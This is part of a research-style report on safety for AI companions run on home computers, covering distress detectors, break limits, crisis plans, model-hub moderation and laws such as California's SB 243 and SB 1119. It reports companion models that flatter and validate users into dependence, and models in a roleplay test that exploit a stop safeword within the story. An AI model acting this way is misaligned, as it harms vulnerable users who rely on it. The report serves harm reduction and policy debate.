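A detector for roleplay could raise fewer false alarms by ignoring threats against other people, since almost any adventure story contains some. In the tests by Areias and colleagues, every false alarm concerned harm to others rather than self-harm. But the detector would then miss the rare user who really intends to hurt someone.

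Fiction can also hide a real crisis, because some people find it easier to let a character say what they feel. The front-end could ask users whether their last message was about the story or themselves. People may not answer truthfully, but asking means the software doesn't have to infer this, and it gives those who want help an easy way to say so.

### Why a prompt works better than a block

The first example had 22 false alarms for every true one. Many users might accept dismissing a line of text 22 times so that one person in danger sees a phone number, but few would accept a block that ruined 22 stories. A block could also hurt the person it is meant to protect, because Farinhas and colleagues warn that it can teach people to hide how they feel. It would achieve little on a home computer, where the user can open another program.

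Hosted services already use milder responses. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, blocks only high-risk conversations and has a middle setting called "Show Resources & Continue". Anthropic uses a detector that deliberately flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm as well as apparent suicidal thoughts. A detector this broad would be a poor basis for blocking conversations, but it is defensible when it only triggers a banner that the user can dismiss.

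People learn to ignore even a gentle prompt if it usually appears when they don't need help. Anthropic gives no figures for how many people contact a helpline after seeing its banner, and no study described here measured whether such prompts prevent suicide attempts. The case for them is that they take little effort and might help.

### Time limits, exits, contacts and warnings

Some useful features need no detector. As of August 2026, SillyTavern's documentation listed no feature for time limits, crisis contacts or noticing distress. Volunteers could add all three, because SillyTavern has its own scripting language and lets extensions react to chat events.

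| Feature | Does it exist? | Who must choose it | Who will switch it off or ignore it | Who is never reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress detector | In hosted services; a proposal for local front-ends | Front-end developers, or users who install an add-on | People tired of false alarms, and people who don't want anyone to stop them | Users of other front-ends or old versions |
| Time limits | In hosted services; a proposal for local front-ends | The user | Anyone absorbed in a conversation | People who see no problem with their use |
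| Button for leaving the story | A proposal | Front-end developers, then the user each time | Few people, since it does nothing until pressed | People who don't realise they need it |
| Offline crisis contacts | A proposal | Front-end developers | People who distrust helplines | People who use a front-end without the list |
| Warnings on character cards | Cards have a place for them, but using it is optional | The card's author | People who skip the notes | People who write their own characters |

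**Time limits.** ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. Anthropic lets users of its chatbot set break reminders and quiet hours, which they can override. A local front-end could easily do the same, because it can track the time and the length of the chat. People could then decide during the day how late they want to chat at night. These limits won't stop anyone determined to continue, but they may help someone who has lost track of time.

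**Leaving the story.** *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of how well models keep to their roles, includes a character that must drop the act when the player says "lantern", asks to stop or shows real distress. A model can fail by treating the safeword as a weakness for the character to exploit in the story. A button would avoid that risk. Pressing it would make the front-end replace the character card with a plain instruction to talk to the user as themselves, ideally with clinical guidance. The story would stay on disk for later. The button would rely less on the model's judgement than a safeword does, although earlier messages could still affect the tone of the model's replies.

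**Crisis contacts.** Hosted services can choose a helpline by the user's location. An offline front-end would have to ask for the user's country during installation and include a list of numbers. An old copy of the software might display a number that no longer works, so the list should carry a date. Users could also add a friend's name, which may feel less official than a helpline and which they can update themselves.

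**Warnings on cards.** The second version of the character card format has a field for notes shown to the user but not to the model. Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1* (2025) lists warnings among its suggested uses. Tavo's *Creator Notes* (2025), a guide to another chat app, suggests describing the character's emotional tone and boundaries there. JanitorAI's *The Basics*, the instructions for a site that hosts characters, requires authors to choose one of two content tags. None of this requires authors to mention what might matter most, such as that a character gets jealous when the user sees friends. A warning can also attract people who want that kind of character.

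SillyTavern's "Author's Note" could also help with long chats. It inserts text at any point in the prompt, as often as the user likes. A safety instruction repeated near the latest message may work better than one at the top of a long conversation, but nobody appears to have tested this with companions.

### Privacy and paternalism

*Sukino's Findings*, a widely shared guide to AI roleplay, tells newcomers that running a model at home is worthwhile for the average user only if they put privacy first or want to avoid usage limits. Many people who run models at home will therefore distrust software that reads every message and judges their state of mind. Keeping the detector on the device only partly addresses this concern, because saved scores would leave a record of the user's worst nights for a partner or parent to find, like the logs that Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama discovered. A detector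 should keep no history, and its code should be open so that others can confirm this.

Reporting people to outsiders would be much worse. *MindGuard* (2024), which is unrelated to the guard models of the same name, proposed a mental health assistant on the user's device that would promptly notify professional institutions when it detected a risk. In the example above, such a system would report 1,998 people who were in no danger along with the 90 who were. People who knew this might stop confiding in their companion or remove the software, even if they would have accepted a private message.

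The complaint about paternalism is also reasonable. An adult who writes grim fiction has not asked for supervision, and a detector that is wrong 24 times out of 25 burdens many people for the sake of a few. Its defenders don't yet have evidence that those few benefit. But if the detector is an optional add-on, most people who later have a crisis won't have installed it.

As a compromise, the front-end could ask every new user what it should do if they ever seem to be in danger. The choices could be to show a helpline, show a message the user has written for themselves, or do nothing. Users would be asked only once, probably on a calm day, and those who chose "nothing" would be left alone. This suits adults better than children, who could choose "nothing", and the front-end cannot tell the two apart.

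### What roleplay communities teach newcomers

Hobbyists already warn each other about some of these dangers. Before the setup instructions, Sukino advises care with AI "for therapy or emotional support", especially for people whose mental health isn't at its best. Sukino's reason is that models "cannot disagree with you for very long" and end up repeating whatever validates the user's habits and views, which agrees with the experiments on warm models described earlier. Sukino is a fellow hobbyist and doesn't try to talk readers out of the hobby.

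The guide also says that models are "not actual artificial intelligences" and can't think or create. This is an outdated description of what current models can do, but it may still be useful to someone who takes a moving reply as proof of good judgement.

Some of the community's other advice could make dependence worse. Sukino encourages users to regenerate replies that are out of character, and links to a guide on removing unwanted text immediately. This improves stories, but someone who relies on a companion for support could use the same habit to delete every reply that disagrees with them. The existing advice could include a sentence telling readers to keep such replies when the conversation is about their own life.

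Moderators of forums and chat groups could do more with what they have:

- Repeat the warning about emotional support in discussions of long relationships with a companion, since people who finished installing the software a year ago won't reread the beginner's guide.
- Provide a template for card notes that covers jealousy, threats of self-harm and discouraging the user from seeing others.
- Share a prompt based on the clinicians' protocol, and report how different models respond to it.
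- Keep a regular thread for people who want to cut down without giving up the hobby.

These are proposals, and each depends on unpaid volunteers. Moderators are not clinicians, so they would need a list of services to refer people to and permission to say they can't handle a crisis alone. Unlike the peers who carry naloxone, a moderator learns of a problem only if somebody posts about it. Members can scroll past a warning, and people who install the software by following a video and never join a group won't see one.

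### What clinicians can ask

A clinician may be the only outsider who hears about a local AI companion. HMP Global Learning Network, which covers medical conferences, reports an estimate that 48.7% of US adults with mental health conditions used language models for psychiatric support in the past year.

epocrates, a medical reference service, describes an American Psychological Association survey of 1,242 psychologists in April 2026. Of these, 22% reported patients who turned to chatbots for friendship and 13% reported patients who did so for intimate relationships. Among psychologists whose patients used chatbots socially or for their mental health, 68% said that these patients felt supported, while 36% had seen dependency develop and 15% had seen distorted thinking or delusions. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited took part, and those with striking cases may have been more likely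 to respond.

In a 2026 *JAMA Psychiatry* article, Shaddy Saba and William Weeks argued that therapists should routinely ask patients about their use of AI. InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* reports that Saba recommends asking without judgment and compares it to asking about substance use. According to Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026), the two also suggest asking whether any conversations were unhelpful or caused problems. In the same piece, the psychiatrist Tom Insel says a chatbot can complement therapy, for example by helping a patient decide what to bring to the next session.

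*How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a clinical guide, has the clinician first identify the need the patient is trying to meet. The clinician then finds out whether the patient is using the tool safely and whether it adds to professional care or replaces it. The longer article the guide is based on, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), is for primary care, where a heavy companion user might first seek help for poor sleep.

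A clinician's tone can determine whether a patient raises the subject again. *Bot Talk* (Pierce, 2026) quotes a Texas psychiatrist who calls chatbots an "easier wrong" in most cases, though he too wants doctors to talk to patients about them. Wallace warns in *Every Mental Health Practice Needs a Position on Clients’ Use of AI* that dismissing AI by reflex can discourage clients from disclosing use that is already affecting them. Someone in love with a fictional character probably expects ridicule, so the clinician's first response matters even more.

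A clinician could ask whether a patient talks regularly to an AI character, because asking which app they use may not uncover a local companion. The clinician could also ask whether a company runs the character or it runs on the patient's own computer, and what it said the last time the patient felt really low. The patient may be able to answer the last question exactly, because the chat software saves the conversation. They could bring a passage to the session, but the choice should remain theirs.

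Clinicians also need to adjust the standard advice about privacy. Saba and Weeks suggest explaining that many companies train their models on users' conversations. This is a fair warning about hosted services but wrong for a local companion, and a patient who knows this may trust the clinician less. The warning might also prompt a patient with a hosted companion to move to a local one, so the clinician should mention that the patient would gain privacy but lose a crisis detector.

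A crisis plan can make up for some of what a local companion lacks. According to Anthropic, such a plan usually lists personal warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make one's surroundings safer. The best time to write one is when the person feels fairly steady. Koko, a nonprofit, offers a free online version that takes about five minutes. It would make sense for a companion user to add the point at which they will close the chat and call somebody. They should keep a copy on paper or on their phone, away from the computer they chat on.

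Much less is known about how to help someone cut down. Small steps would best fit the harm reduction principles of Hawk and colleagues. A patient might begin by ending chats at midnight, or by telling a friend one thing each week that they would otherwise tell only the companion. Insisting that they delete the character could backfire if it left them grieving or feeling guilty. A patient who is ready for a break could give the companion's files to a friend for a month.

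Training for clinicians has started to appear. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America describes a free interactive course on recognising, documenting and responding to patients' AI use. A small pilot programme for clinicians drew more interest than it could accommodate. But clinicians may not ask about AI use, patients may decline to answer, and people who aren't in care won't be asked. Stamatis and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6.9% of people with mental disorders worldwide receive effective treatment.

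### What families can do

The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions*, guidance for professionals who treat young people, says that most children use AI out of boredom or for homework, but that others turn to it because they are grieving or lonely, or because they want advice they feel uncomfortable asking their family for. It warns that the relief AI gives them can turn into dependency. A parent who reacts with anger confirms that the child was right not to ask at home. It is probably better to ask first, with curiosity, who the character is and what it is good at, and to discuss any limits later.

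Relatives can notice changes in behaviour that no company can see, such as when someone stops sleeping, drops a friend or starts to describe the companion's opinions as facts. They may also be able to open the chat files. This could be justified in an emergency, but routinely reading them in secret risks damaging the trust that would lead the person to ask for help, and the person may respond by hiding the files better. Parents can also use the controls built into a child's device, though they can't rely on these to tell them what a conversation means.

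Agreements about use are more likely to hold if the user helps to write them. A couple might agree not to use an AI companion during meals, and a teenager might agree to keep computers out of the bedroom at night if the rest of the family does the same. An adult can refuse such an agreement. People who live alone may have nobody to suggest one, and they may also be among those who rely on a companion most.

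A worried relative can get advice without the user's cooperation. Many crisis helplines also talk to people who are concerned about someone else, and can suggest how to raise the subject.

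## What can model hubs, laws and device controls reach?

Several people and companies handle the parts of a local companion before the user can talk to it. The model may pass from its developer to a hobbyist who removes its refusals and then to a republisher who compresses it. The user then downloads it along with a front-end and a character card, often from three different sites. At each step, somebody could refuse to supply the part, give a warning or check the user's age. After the last download, only controls on the user's device and people nearby can still intervene.

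| Who | What they could do | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train good behaviour into the weights; set licence terms | Altered copies by anonymous hobbyists, who have little to fear from a licence |
| Hub | Remove, gate, label or demote a model | Copies on other hubs and on people's disks |
| Republisher | Decline to convert a model; pass on its warnings | Other republishers, and users who convert files themselves |
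| Character-card site | Remove cards, require warnings, check ages | Cards that users write themselves |
| Operating system | Send an age signal; enforce a parent's limits | Other computers and other operating systems |
| User | Choose a careful model; keep safeguards switched on | Dangers that the user doesn't notice |

A card site is the easiest of these to bypass, because a card is mostly text that a user can write in a few minutes. But the site can still protect someone who would never write a card for a controlling partner but might download one without reading the description. Republishers may be the most useful people to persuade, because three accounts produced about half of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs census, and the largest takes requests and could turn them down.

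### What a hub can do

Hugging Face bans sexual material involving minors and anything unlawful, according to ConductAtlas' summary of its rules, *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The hub can remove content and suspend accounts. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that others will use their models to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The rules don't seem to ban a model just for lacking refusals, since thousands of models on the hub are advertised as lacking them.

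Enforcement has been patchy. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, which broke the hub's own policy. For AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), researchers gave nine leading image-editing models one plain instruction to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. Companions mostly produce text, but rules for their models will also have little force if nobody checks how the models behave.

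In August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce such images, and used it to find offending apps hosted by Hugging Face. A hub could similarly test companion models by running its most downloaded roleplay models through one of the benchmarks described earlier and posting the results on each model's page. Users could then see how a model treats a person in distress, which no tag on the hub currently shows.

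Hugging Face's nearest equivalent to an age gate is a tag that marks a model as "not for all audiences". According to Hugging Face, visitors to a tagged page see a pop-up, which they can dismiss with one click or switch off permanently in their settings. The tag blocks nobody, although ConductAtlas' *Not-For-All-Audiences Content Tagging* calls it a content gate. A real age check would have to cover adults too, and could leave a record linking people's identities to the models they download. People who run models at home for privacy would have good reason to avoid a hub that kept such records.

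Model hubs could put warning labels on more models than they do now. A hub has information about which models people made by compressing, merging or fine-tuning others. Lin and colleagues used these relationships to find uncensored models. A hub could use them to pass a label from an altered model to every copy, even when republishers leave it off.

Deciding what the label should say is harder. Publishers already put "uncensored" in their models' names because it attracts downloads, so an official label with the same word might attract more. A label saying that a model agrees with false beliefs much more often than the original does would attract hardly anyone and would be useful to companion users.

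A hub can also leave a model available but stop recommending it in search results and popularity lists. This would affect people who browse the hub, but not those who follow a link from a guide or forum. There appear to be no published figures on how many downloads begin with a hub's own search, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A model hub can also make a model slightly harder to use. When a hobbyist uploaded GPT-4chan, a model trained on an abusive forum, Hugging Face first switched off the features that let visitors try it in a browser or deploy it with one click. Staff later blocked access completely, and some users objected.

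### What happens after a removal

Civitai, a hub used mainly for image models, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people, which provides a rough test of large-scale removal. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* then found about 5,000 of them, around one in ten, on Hugging Face, another large hub. The deletions didn't make the models unobtainable, but they may have made the other nine in ten harder to find, unless those moved to places the reporter didn't check.

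Removal would probably work less well for popular uncensored language models, because other people's accounts hold many copies of them. Republishing is concentrated in a few accounts, which makes enforcement easier at first because a hub could act against three accounts instead of a thousand. But the tools for compressing a model are free and the originals are public, so a new republisher could replace an old one. One of the three largest republishers disappeared in 2026, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly it was replaced or where its users went.

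Some users predict that bans would push downloads to less trustworthy sources. This seems likely for people who already want a particular model. Hugging Face displays a model's description, its discussions and the account it came from, which help a careful user spot a bad file. An anonymous file-sharing site may offer none of this, and the download may contain malicious code. A switch to such sites seems less likely for people who are only curious and would give up after a failed search. The effect of a ban depends heavily on which group is larger, and tracking the same models across several hubs before and after a removal would help show this.

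Hubs also make mistakes and apply their rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face took down several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice, one of them for serving "political purposes", but left up models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice. A hub with broad power to remove "harmful" companions could be just as inconsistent about gay romance, political satire or fiction about abuse. Uncensored models also have lawful uses, such as summarising violent court cases accurately. The argument for removal is strongest for material with no lawful audience, and much weaker for a model that just refuses fewer requests.

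### Which laws apply to a companion at home?

Six laws come up most often in this debate, and only one clearly makes it a crime to keep something on a home computer.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has duties | Does it reach a companion that a user assembles at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Operators of companion platforms | Not the user; possibly the front-end's developers |
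| California SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start in July 2027 | Anyone who makes a companion chatbot available | Not the user; more likely the seller of a ready-made app |
| California AB 1043, amended by AB 1856 | Starts in January 2027 | Operating system companies, app stores and app developers | Possibly the front-end, but not the weights or the card |
| Australia's online safety standards | In force since December 2024 | Online services, including sites that distribute models | Only the download |
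| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | Developers, and people who retrain a model on a huge scale | No |
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Passed in April 2026 | Anyone who adapts, possesses or supplies one | Yes, but only for images |

SB 243 applies to any operator who makes a companion chatbot "platform" available to a user in California (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). The operator must tell users that the companion is artificial if they could reasonably believe otherwise. It must also have a protocol against suicidal content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, it must report each year how many of these referrals it made. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

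A person who sets up a companion for their own use has no operator. It is less clear whether the volunteers who develop a front-end are operators, because the law defines a platform only as one that "allows a user to engage with companion chatbots". Read literally, this definition covers SillyTavern. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that compliance may depend on subjective interpretations, and no court appears to have considered a front-end. If the law did apply, volunteers could easily add a crisis notice, but to report how often it appeared, they would have to collect data from people who chose the software for its privacy.

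California's governor signed SB 1119 in September 2026, along with other bills on children's internet use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, which drops the word "platform" and covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available in the state. Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. By default, a child can use the companion for one hour per session and two hours a day, and the companion doesn't remember earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from simulating romantic interest in a child, flattering them excessively or discouraging them from taking breaks.

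The list of forbidden behaviours fits the evidence on warmth and agreement better than a rule about refusals would. How much the law helps local users depends on how they got their companion. A company that sold an app whose character, memory and model all ran on the buyer's phone would never see a conversation, but it would still be making a companion available, and it could build in the time limits before release. The law therefore seems to reach ready-made local companions. It is much less able to reach a companion whose weights, software and character came from three unrelated people, since none of them supplied the whole companion.

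SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for users whom an operator knows to be minors, such as a break reminder every three hours. California laws usually take effect on 1 January, but the replacement rules don't start until 1 July 2027, so neither set appears to apply in the first half of 2027, even to hosted companions.

**AB 1043** requires operating system providers to ask for the age of a device's main user when someone sets up an account. A device mainly used by a child can then send apps a signal with an age bracket but no name (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1856*, 2026). An app's developer must request the signal when the user downloads and opens the app. The law makes the developer responsible for knowing the user's age bracket, so that other laws, such as SB 1119, can apply, but it doesn't require the app to block anyone.

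The amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) covers only one of the three things that a home user downloads, the front-end. It defines an application as a program that a person can run and excludes components that aren't offered as stand-alone programs. Weights and character cards don't run by themselves, so downloading them shouldn't trigger a signal. Front-end developers may have to request the signal if the site that distributes their program counts as an app store. The amendments exempt anyone who distributes an operating system, such as Linux, under a licence that lets people copy and modify it. The exemption also mentions applications, but it is part of the definition of an operating system provider, so it may not cover volunteers who develop an open-source front-end. Either way, a user can delete the request from open-source code.

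Australia's standards cover the worst categories of material, including child sexual exploitation and pro-terror content, and treat sites that distribute AI models as a separate category. They can influence what a hub offers, but have no effect on a file after someone has downloaded it. The duty Hugging Face places on people who upload models covers the same two kinds of material, which suggests that one country's rules can change a hub's policy for users everywhere. Neither the standards nor the policy covers companions that flatter users, make them dependent or fail to notice a crisis.

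Under the EU AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can take on a developer's legal responsibility for the result. But the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest this should normally happen only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a hobbyist would have to fine-tune it on about 5 trillion to reach that level. Ordinary roleplay fine-tunes and refusal removal use a tiny fraction of this. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of a deployer.

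The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says that a new UK offence makes it illegal to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Act's definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so it can cover model weights on a home computer. It doesn't cover a companion that only writes text, because it applies only to things that produce images. A separate offence, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers people who make, adapt or supply tools for creating fake intimate images.

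The Crime and Policing Act 2026 takes effect on 29 June 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences* adds that some provisions came into force earlier and others still await regulations, so the date for a particular offence needs checking. The Act also requires AI chatbots to protect users from illegal content, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). A company that runs a chatbot can carry out that duty, but nobody is there to do so when the model is a file on someone's disk.

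### Sexual text about fictional children

UpGuard found sexual roleplay about fictional children. In both the United States and Britain, the legality of such text depends heavily on whether it leaves the home.

American federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, so text can't be child pornography, but it can be obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test, as quoted in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The word "describes" means the test covers writing. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld convictions, some of them for obscene emails about the sexual abuse of children.

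Those emails had travelled over the internet. Private possession is different because of *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 case about obscene films in a man's house. The Supreme Court held that the state has no business telling people at home "what books he may read or what films he may watch". Later cases made an exception for images of real children, because the images record abuse and the demand for them encourages more of it. In 2002 the court refused to extend that reasoning to computer-generated images that involved no real child and were not obscene.

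*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Judge Lee, 2026) tests how the law treats obscene generated images kept at home. Prosecutors accuse Anderegg of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children who don't exist. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending them to a minor. On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, but the other three charges remain.

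The government gave four reasons to punish possession at home. It argued that offenders could use the images to groom children, that the images could make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that generated images make it harder to prove that a real child appears in a picture. The judges had misgivings about applying the 2002 decision to modern AI, but found that the Supreme Court had already rejected all four arguments and that they had to follow it. Two of the three asked the Supreme Court for further guidance. Calvert (2026) repeated that request in November in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*.

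The ruling is narrow. It concerns one defendant's possession of images at home, and it binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It doesn't decide whether people may generate such images at home, since the production charge goes ahead. It doesn't protect people who get the images from someone else. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, another appeals court upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, reasoning that the Constitution does not protect obscenity, whether the children depicted are real or fictional.

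An obscene story that a local companion writes and that never leaves the user's computer therefore seems to have strong protection in the United States. *Stanley* mentions books as well as films, and the statute in Anderegg's case covers only visual depictions. However, no court appears to have ruled on text from a local model. People who shared servers like the ones UpGuard observed would have weaker protection, because the stories passed between computers over the internet.

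In England and Wales, the main offences of possessing child abuse material cover photographs, realistic fakes and other images such as drawings, but not text. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 does cover writing, but it punishes publishing obscene material or holding it in order to publish it for gain. The Court of Appeal decided in 2012 that a private online chat with one other person can count as publication. A user may therefore commit an offence under the Act by sharing a story, but not by keeping it private. However, possessing text with advice on how to abuse children has been a crime since 2015, even if nobody else sees it, and a companion's story could contain such advice.

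### What parents and devices can block

On a phone or tablet, most apps come from an official store, and a parent can usually require approval for each one. Parents have less control over desktop computers, which are the most likely to have a suitable graphics card. A parent can still block the main model hubs and character card sites, set hours of use, and give a teenager an account that can't install software.

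A technically able teenager can get around many of these measures. Some programs run without installation, a friend can pass on a model offline, and blocking one hub leaves many other sites available. Someone with physical control of a computer may be able to replace its operating system. A teenager could also use a different computer. Often they don't need to do any of this, because they can open a hosted companion with a poor age check in any browser.

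Age signals have similar weaknesses. California's AB 1043 relies on the age the account holder enters and doesn't require proof. If a teenager borrows a parent's computer, it sends the parent's age, and the law imposes no liability for what happens when someone else uses a shared device.

Device limits are probably the most useful of these tools for local companions. Setting the computer to lock at 11 p.m. works whatever model is running, and nobody has to read the conversation or recognise the software. Requiring a parent's password for new programs also helps, because the teenager has to ask, so the parent finds out and can discuss it. These controls may stop a curious child from drifting into heavy use, but they are unlikely to stop a determined one. Nobody appears to have tested any of them with local companions.

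### Should anyone restrict supply?

People who favour restriction can point out that most users depend on what others publish, so fewer uncensored models on well-known hubs should mean fewer people come across one. Restriction can help even if some people get around it. Sri Lanka's pesticide bans saved lives even though some people switched to other methods of suicide, and most of the models deleted from Civitai did not turn up on Hugging Face. Hub restrictions also protect people in crisis without needing their cooperation.

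The case for targeting uncensored models is weaker because nobody has linked particular ones to harm among companion users, whereas researchers had identified Sri Lanka's most harmful pesticides. A ban on removing a model's refusals would also not cover the unaltered models and those fine-tuned for warmth that did badly in some of the tests described earlier. Even if a hub deleted every uncensored model, a lonely person could still download a companion that agreed with everything they said.

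Opponents of restriction start from the privacy of the home, because a ban on possession can be enforced only by searching people's devices or installing software that reports what they do. Anderegg's case suggests that police can often pursue those who harm others without such surveillance. Police learned of him because Meta reported images he allegedly sent to a minor on Instagram. But the case also supports restriction, because nobody would have known about the images if he had kept them to himself.

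The evidence that private fantasy leads to abuse is also unsettled. The judges in Anderegg's case reviewed some of the research and called the results inconclusive. One government study found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child abuse images had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during the offence. The same agency had earlier reported that most research did not show that viewing such images causes sexual offences when other risk factors are absent. Both reports deal with offenders who had images, so they are weak evidence about people who write fiction with a companion, and weaker still about the vast majority whose stories involve only adults.

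Age checks raise a related objection, because a rule meant for children can take away adults' anonymity. EFF, an American digital rights group, opposed a version of AB 1856 that would have made web browsers and websites collect users' ages. Lawmakers dropped that plan and exempted open-source operating systems. EFF then withdrew its opposition to the bill, but it still argues that the underlying law threatens anonymity, privacy and security. An age signal that gives one of four age brackets and no name reveals much less than an identity document, but it is much easier to fake, and a stronger check would require users to give up more privacy.

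The two sides disagree less than it may seem, because a right to keep something at home doesn't oblige anyone to supply it. For decades, American courts have protected the possession of obscene material at home without recognising a right to buy it, sell it or send it across state lines. A hub could follow the same principle by refusing to host models and cards made for sexual material about children, labelling and demoting models that do badly in tests of distress, and not interfering with what people already have. It is less clear whether governments in the United States could go further and forbid the publication of uncensored models, because courts might treat publishing weights as speech. A government that tried would need better evidence of harm than anyone has yet collected.
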